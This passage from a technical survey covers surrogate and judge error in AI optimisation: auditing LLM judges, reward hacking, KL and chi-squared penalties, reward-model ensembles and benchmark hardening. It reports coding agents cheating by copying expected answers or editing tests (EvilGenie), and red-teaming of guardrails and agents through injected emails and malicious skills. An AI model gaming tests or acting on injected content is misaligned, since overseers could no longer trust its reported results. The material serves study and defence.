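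*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight in both terms. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The weight that minimises the variance is

(covariance of label and prediction) / [(1 + n/N) × σ_f²]

In the example this is 0.132 / (1.25 × 0.24), or 0.44, and the margin narrows to ±5.2 points. The audit with 100 labels from each group still does slightly better, at ±4.9. (The ±4.6 given earlier treats the judge's flag rate of 40% as exact, while the margins here allow for chance variation in it.)

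*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) adapts the method to comparing two systems and tests it on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. For each input, the method uses the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their automatic scores. When unlabelled inputs far outnumber labelled ones, the automatic scores save about r² of the human labels, where r is the correlation between these two differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves 81%. A correlation of −0.5 also saves a quarter, because its sign can be estimated from the labels.

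For comparing policies, r is more informative than the ordinary correlation between judge scores and labels. Suppose some goals are easy to attack and others hard, and a judge scores the easy goals high and the hard ones low, whichever policy made the attack. Its scores will correlate well with the labels, but the differences in its scores between two policies will be mostly noise, so using them will barely reduce the number of labels needed.

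Angelopoulos and colleagues first assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution, although they extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift. An optimiser changes the distribution of outputs during training, so labels from an early stage can't simply correct the judge's verdicts at a later one. They also assume that the predictor (here, the judge) is independent of the data, so a team can't train the judge on the audit labels and then use the same labels to measure its error.

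Training the generator against the judge doesn't break either assumption. Once training stops, the generator and judge are both fixed, and the team can draw fresh attacks and label a random sample of them. Labels on attacks saved from the training run would describe only those attacks, which may differ from what the final generator produces.

The margins also rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when the labels include only a few successes. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for small samples, but it assumes that the score differences are spread symmetrically around their average. No version of the method can correct the labels. If people systematically mistake harmless answers for harmful ones, the estimate will converge to a value that includes that error.

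### Agreement with a judge that is wrong

Teams often test a new judge by checking how well it agrees with the one they already use. A perfect judge can do badly on this test. If the current judge is right 90% of the time, a judge that is always right will agree with it only 90% of the time, while an exact copy of the current judge will agree every time.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The team trained an attack generator against guardrails, which filter a language model's inputs and outputs, in a financial-services application. In each of 50 rounds, the generator wrote 12 attacks for each of four goals. For goals that needed a judgement of meaning, a language model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance with the relevant policy. The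 generator's reward was 1 minus this score, and a score below 0.25 counted as a break.

Manual checks in earlier evaluations found that the reward could overstate the number of real breaks. Some apparent successes can come from the test system, for example when a guardrail is unavailable or lets everything through after a fault. Liu and colleagues therefore treat an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as full compliance and exclude it from training.

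They also check that the attack is valid. In one task, the generator tries to get a specified piece of personal information past a detector. If the attack leaves that information out, the detector is right not to flag it. The team compared several ways of checking that the information was present, using 800 examples from its own generator. TypeSafe Jev, a commercial decision model, had the lowest error rates. It reported the information as present in 2.5% of the cases where it was absent and missed it in 3.0% of the cases where it was present. Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model, had error rates of 3.0% and 3.5%, too close to Jev's to show which is better. A text-matching system had rates of 5% and 19%. Reporting absent information as present rewards the generator for an invalid attack, while missing information that is present discards a valid attack that the generator could have learned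 from.

Liu and colleagues compared other models' verdicts on the replies with past verdicts by Opus, the incumbent judge. Laya, a small open model, agreed with Opus on 52.7% of replies before training on Opus's verdicts and 92.3% afterwards. Jev, which had no such training, agreed on 80.3%. It rarely flagged anything Opus had not, but it flagged only 66.5% of the breaks Opus had credited.

These agreement rates don't show that Laya matches Opus better. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply that Opus credited a break in about 57% of the replies used to test Jev, but in only about 21% of those used to test Laya. A judge that never flagged a break would have agreed with Opus about 43% of the time on Jev's set and 79% on Laya's.

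The team then looked for attacks that Opus had wrongly judged successful. It found 274 cases in which Opus's explanation suggested that the reply had done something undesirable but unrelated to the attack's goal. A researcher reviewed the goal, success criterion and reply in each case and confirmed that none of the attacks had achieved its goal. A judge's rate of agreement with Opus on this set is therefore its error rate. Jev rejected 223 of the attacks (81.4%).

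A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100% on the same test, so Jev's rejection rate means little on its own. Jev rejected only about 34% of all the breaks that Opus credited, so it was much more likely to reject the known mistakes than an average credited break. This is reasonable evidence that Jev can recognise this kind of error, but it doesn't show how many genuine breaks Jev also rejects, because nobody checked a random sample of the breaks that Opus credited. Liu and colleagues did not test Laya on the 274 cases, though its training on Opus's verdicts may have taught it the same mistakes.

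The team acknowledges several other limits. Only one person reviewed the cases, so the team can't estimate how often a second reviewer would disagree. They also selected the cases from suspicious explanations, so the set doesn't show how common such errors are, and it leaves out any errors that Opus explained convincingly. Some of the errors may have been ordinary mistakes that the generator never learned to exploit. Because the team replayed old verdicts instead of training a generator with a different judge, the experiment doesn't show whether a better judge would lead to better attacks.

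### Cheaper checks

Re-scoring with a second judge needs no human labels. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, used it to check a benchmark of prompt injection through emails, calendar entries and other content that an AI agent reads. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them, so it might have overrated their success. GPT-5.4 re-scored 178 recorded attempts and agreed with Haiku in 164 of them (92.1%) on whether the attack had done harm. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, only GPT-5.4 found harm, so Haiku counted fewer attacks as harmful than GPT-5.4 did.

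Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.842. If p is the observed agreement and q the agreement expected from two independent judges that flag at the same rates, then

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q) = (0.921 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.842

This is fairly good evidence that Haiku did not favour its own attacks, but it doesn't rule out errors that the judges share. Both flagged the same 89 attempts, and if 20 of those were harmless, agreement and kappa would be the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often make the same mistakes. The risk is probably smaller in *AgentRedBench*, because each success criterion names something observable, such as an email sent to a particular address.

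Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement, provided the team also measures it before optimisation. The judges may disagree from the start, as the predictors did in the dispute over generated molecules, or because one is unsuited to the data, like the Danish classifier in the DiveR-CT experiments. If the disagreement grows during training, the generator may be exploiting errors made only by the judge that supplies its reward.

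Programmers can hold back some of the tests to check whether a coding agent is cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained test cases, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. They hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. A solution that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one was suspect.

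Three commercial agents produced 14 such solutions. Human reviewers found that seven involved cheating and three relied on shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case. Three shortcut solutions passed the hidden tests as well as the visible ones, because both sets came from the same collection and had the same gaps. Some attempts at cheating failed even the visible tests, so a check that starts with passing solutions would miss them.

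Gabor and colleagues also had language models read the solutions. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. But people mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so cheating that every check missed would not be counted. The same judge might also do worse on larger programs. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with language-model judges.

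Human review of execution traces, the records of what an agent did, is slower but can catch errors that two judges share. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-as-Skill*, studied malicious "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to help with a task. They used one judge to build their dataset and another for the final evaluation. For each judge, they sampled equal numbers of reported successes and failures and checked the traces for the specific harmful effect. Merely reading the malicious content did not count as a success.

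Reviewers confirmed 88% of the successes reported by the first judge and 96% of those reported by the second. They confirmed every reported failure in both samples, though Yang and colleagues caution that this doesn't imply a zero error rate overall. If the 88% applies to the whole dataset, about 25 of its 206 "attack-confirmed" cases never caused the intended harm. We would expect some false successes because an attack agent kept rewriting each skill until the first judge, which was fallible, reported success or the attempts ran out. But the two judges also differed in other ways, so the audit can't isolate the cause of the lower confirmation rate.

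The judge's 96% precision may not hold in every condition of the final evaluation. In one set of tests, the reported ASR was 48.2% without a defence and 10.4% with the team's own defence. If the judge's precision was 96% without the defence, it counted about 3.6% of failed attacks as successes. If it made this error at the same rate against the defence, only about 7.1% of attacks would really have succeeded there, and its precision would be 68%. The defence would then be more effective than reported. Auditing the judge separately in each condition would settle the question.

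Even careful reviewers can see only what the trace records. If an agent edits a file or setting and the edit does harm only after the recording ends, it may look ordinary in the trace, and both the judge and the reviewer may count the attack as a failure.

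## Limiting the damage from surrogate error

When an audit shows that the surrogate no longer tracks the true objective, the simplest response is to stop optimising and go back to an earlier copy of the policy. A designer who wants to keep optimising can penalise the policy for moving too far, lower the scores that seem least reliable, correct the surrogate with new gold scores, or reward scores only up to a threshold, as DiveR-CT does. These remedies address different errors, so one may help where another does nothing.

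### Staying close to the starting policy

With the KL penalty, designers keep the policy near outputs like those in the surrogate's training data by training it to

maximise (average surrogate reward) − λ × D(π ‖ π₀)

where D is the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This helps with errors on unfamiliar outputs, but not with errors on outputs that the starting policy already produces often. It also discourages good changes along with bad ones. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, a designer wants the policy to move wherever the improvement is real. In the OpenAI experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and did not raise the best gold score.

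Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different penalty. They call a surrogate an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the starting policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy, although overoptimisation can begin well before true reward falls that low.

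Their penalty uses the policy's occupancy measure μ, the distribution of states and actions it visits, with later steps discounted. The chi-squared divergence from the starting policy's occupancy measure μ₀ is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1, summed over all states s and actions a

Let P be the gain in average surrogate reward and T the gain in average true reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

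T ≥ [P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean zero and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy. The surrogate then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder N, which also has mean zero and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under the new policy, the average surrogate reward is rT + √(1 − r²) × (average of N). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift of χ² in the distribution can raise the average of N to at most √χ². Substituting this limit and solving for T gives the bound.

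Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy has gained one standard deviation on the surrogate. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. If the policy needed a χ² of 4 to achieve the same gain, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. The condition for safety resembles the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, with √(1 − r²) in place of sin θ. It leads to the objective

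maximise (average surrogate reward) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the surrogate's standard deviation under the starting policy. A weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty.

This method is attractive because a designer can estimate r from gold scores on ordinary outputs, but the estimate can miss rare outputs with a very low true reward. Suppose one output in a million has a true reward 1,000 below average, and the surrogate gives it an average score. If the true reward otherwise has a variance of 1, these outputs double that variance and reduce the correlation r from 0.8 to 0.57. A sample of 1,000 gold scores would miss them 99.9% of the time, and the designer would then set the penalty too low.

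The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If a policy raises the probability of one output from 0.5 to 0.7, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats and χ² is 0.16. If it raises the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is again 0.08 nats, but χ² is 100. The second change is more dangerous, because the surrogate was probably not trained on anything like that output. The χ² penalty would also be large for policies that exploit heavy-tailed errors while barely increasing the KL divergence.

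Using occupancy measures matters when actions have lasting effects. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the surrogate put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy eventually let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on differences in actions would stay small in this case, whereas one based on differences in the states visited would reflect the drift. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two penalties are equivalent.

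Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. A higher true reward is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands:

| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control | Chatbot | Tomato-watering grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
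| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions | 9.17 |

Each figure is the median of five training runs. In the occupancy rows, the divergence covers both states and actions, and a second neural network estimated it because it could not be computed exactly. The evidence for using occupancy is strong in glucose control, where neither penalty on actions improved on the starting policy. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker for chatbots, since the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 across the KL runs.

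The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer would need gold scores to do the same. Staying close to the reference policy can rule out most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65, far above any of the penalised policies.

Conservative training at one stage doesn't necessarily prevent reward exploitation at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited the surrogate reward more when they later trained on their own outputs. The surrogate was an ensemble of three small reward models, so the size of the effect may depend on that choice.

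### Distrusting uncertain predictions

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar outputs alike. An ensemble, a group of predictors trained separately for the same task, may show which of them the surrogate scores unreliably. If the predictors disagree about an output, at least some of them must be wrong. There are three common ways to combine their scores r₁, …, r_k:

- Mean: the average of the k scores.
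- Minimum: the lowest of the k scores, also called worst-case optimisation.
- Variance-penalised: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores, also called uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Suppose three reward models score three answers, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | True reward | Model scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
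| B | 0.6 | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.5 | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The first model alone would choose B. If A and B were the only answers, the mean would also choose B, because one large error outweighs two fairly accurate scores. The other two rules would choose A. But all three rules rank C highest, because the models make the same mistake about it and their agreement makes the score seem reliable.

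Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for a cautious score:

r\* = −b × ln(average of e^(−r/b))

r\* approaches the mean as b grows and the minimum as b approaches zero. For large b, expanding the logarithm gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the variance-penalised score. This approximation is poor when the models disagree strongly. With b = 1, the full formula gives B a score of 1.12, but the variance-penalised score is −0.58, which is lower than the score from any of the three models. A designer who uses the variance penalty may therefore reject some unusual but good outputs.

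In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found large benefits from ensembles. They repeated the OpenAI design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and ensembles of five small reward models, which learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people.

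With these noisy labels, using an ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model (70% in the abstract). The gold score never fell with the minimum or variance-penalised rules, but it did fall with the mean. Without label noise, the improvement was up to about 30%. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

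Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to make 25 reward models per task and model size. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. On one summarisation task, the largest averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time, and reinforcement learning increased their disagreement.

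Reward model ensembles whose members had different starting models worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. Some faults remained because every member had them. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote too much, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts.

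The two studies are compatible. Some of the errors in Coste and colleagues' study came from randomly reversed labels, which models trained with different seeds may fit differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences, which may contain consistent biases that every model learns. The studies also used different tests, and a rising gold score doesn't rule out formulaic answers if the gold model also scores them highly.

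In the earlier best-of-1,000 example, averaging predictors helps less when they share errors. With one predictor, the winner had an average true value of 2.29, compared with 3.24 for perfect selection. Averaging five predictors with independent errors would raise it to 2.96. If the predictors shared half of their error variance, averaging five would raise it only to 2.56, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 2.65.

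More recent work supports the warning about shared errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors on the outputs that optimisation reaches. It cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error, perhaps because all its members came from the same language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general approach as subtracting a multiple of an uncertainty score from the estimated reward. This helps only where the score is high when the estimate is wrong.

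Taking the minimum can also fail when the models' scores have different baselines. Reward models trained on comparisons learn only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt five points lower than the others. The minimum is then that model's score, and the rest of the ensemble has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model to keep its scores centred near zero. They still found the minimum worse than their other rules, whereas Coste and colleagues found it effective.

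Ensembles are also limited by the computing resources they need, especially when their members need separate pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews less demanding versions, such as adding several output layers to one shared network or averaging the parameters of several models. One comparison it cites found that giving each member its own small set of extra weights inside the network worked better than giving it only a separate output layer. These versions save resources by sharing most of the network, which also makes shared errors more likely.

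### Measuring again during optimisation

New gold scores can correct errors that every predictor shares. The designer optimises for a while, samples outputs from the current policy and scores them on the true objective. The designer then adds these scores to the training data, retrains the surrogate and continues optimising against the new version. Unlike the original training data, the new scores cover the outputs that the policy now produces.

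Each correction to the surrogate also changes which outputs score highest. Suppose the surrogate gives good outputs at most 0.70, but gives one kind of bad output 0.95 and another 0.90. The first search finds the kind that scores 0.95. After retraining corrects that score, the next search finds the kind that scores 0.90, which was rare among the outputs people had just labelled. Every round therefore needs new measurements, and the designer doesn't know in advance how many rounds it will take. Retraining may also make some correct predictions wrong.

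*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this approach to repair world models. It shows a labeller two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic, then trains the simulator to give the preferred one a higher probability. The question has to be about realism, because a labeller asked about success might prefer a transition in which the agent reaches its goal by passing through a wall. RENEW requests more labels for states where an ensemble of simulators disagrees, and updates this choice of states after each round.

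With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the labelled states were chosen evenly. In 20 × 20 mazes the gain was smaller, from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% when states were chosen evenly. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped in these larger mazes. In the puzzle game Sokoban, choosing states evenly made the simulator worse, while RENEW improved it.

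However, a program with access to the true transitions supplied the labels, so the results don't show how well human labellers would do. The experiments measured the simulators' errors and uncertainty, but not how policies trained in the repaired simulators would perform in the real environment. Because RENEW searches for disagreement between simulators, it is likely to miss errors they all share.

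Repairing a reward model does not change what the policy learned from the old one. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore repaired the reward model first and then retrained the policy against it. They searched for cases where a small chat model gave a harmful answer, its reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, or both. The search produced 4,000 samples in nine hours on eight high-end processors. Repairing the reward model and retraining the policy took another four hours.

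The share of attempts that exposed a weakness fell from 63.5% in the first search to 4.3% in a second search after the repairs. On HarmBench, the share of answers that a judge rated completely safe rose from 75% to 95%. Repairing only the policy, with 3,000 samples and the original reward model, reached 86%, while repairing both the policy and the reward model with 2,000 samples reached 91%. This suggests that correcting the reward model helped. The repairs also increased refusals of harmless requests from 7% to 10% on one benchmark.

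The evidence depends heavily on the judge. Three human annotators agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones, but they checked only 100 answers, all from the first search. The second search used the same kind of attack as the first, so the 4.3% doesn't show how well the repaired system would resist other kinds. For example, Liang and colleagues say the system was not designed to withstand optimised suffixes.

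### Patching a benchmark's verifier

The same cycle applies to proxies that a program measures, such as the tests that decide whether a coding agent has completed a task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated the cycle with three language-model agents. A "hacker" tries to pass the tests without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the tests to reject the exploit, and a "solver" checks that a legitimate solution still passes. It repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

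The researchers ran the loop on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then tested the results with a stronger model that had not taken part and could not see the tests:

| Measurement | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that passed | 39.2% | 16.7% | −22.5 |
| Attacks that passed and that a judge considered real exploits | 31.5% | 12.7% | −18.8 |
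| Honest attempts that passed | 76.1% | 65.2% | −10.9 |

The second row leaves out runs where the attacking model ignored its instructions and solved the task properly. The reduction is smaller in points but slightly larger in proportion (60% instead of 57%), so the main result doesn't depend on counting those runs. Published exploits that people had found were harder to stop, and their success rate fell by 11.0 points, or 6.5 after the judge's filtering.

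The third row shows that the repairs also made the tests reject some honest solutions. This problem was worse on a second benchmark, KernelBench, where the researchers replaced the solver with a single reference solution to save money. By the last round, the tests rejected every attack, but also every honest solution from two other models. After one extra call to the fixer relaxed two of the checks, the tests accepted 98% and 92% of the two models' honest solutions and still rejected every attack.

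A patch can also make other attacks easier. In a version of the Terminal Bench experiment where the hacker could not read the tests, the repairs raised the success rate of the published exploits by 7.8 percentage points after filtering. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never discovered such exploits, while the fixer's additions gave those exploits more to use. The experiments cost about $5,000 in model fees, and the main KernelBench runs took about two days on an eight-processor machine.

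### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between scoring more candidates with the surrogate and measuring more of them directly. In the best-of-1,000 example, if the team accurately measured the surrogate's top ten candidates and kept the best, the winner's average true value would rise from 2.29 to about 3.0. To reach that with the surrogate alone, the team would have to score roughly 60,000 candidates instead of 1,000. The ten measurements are therefore the better use of the budget unless each costs more than generating and scoring about 5,900 candidates.

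That calculation assumes independent errors. If all ten top candidates have the same fault, measuring them won't find a good one, but it will reveal the fault. The team should then retrain the surrogate rather than enlarge the search, which would only find more candidates with the same fault.

Finding the exact stopping point is usually less valuable. In the earlier OpenAI curve, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, but stopping at 4 or 9 nats loses only 4% of the gain. A few widely spaced audits would be enough to stop within that range. More frequent audits make sense if the true reward might collapse suddenly or if a decline would be dangerous.

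Cheaper labels can be worse value if training needs many more of them. In the RENEW experiments, training a Sokoban simulator from scratch on a million preference labels gave about the same error as training it on 1,000 directly observed transitions. Each preference label would therefore have to cost about a thousandth as much as a transition to be worth using there.

The team can't know at the start which errors it will meet, so it makes sense to use the labels in stages. With 1,000 labels, it could use 200 to audit the starting policy and another 200 after a first period of optimisation. If the gold score is still rising, more optimisation is a better use of the money. If the gold score has stalled while the surrogate score keeps rising, the team could label 400 of the current policy's outputs and retrain the surrogate. It should use the last 200 labels to audit fresh outputs from the final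 policy.
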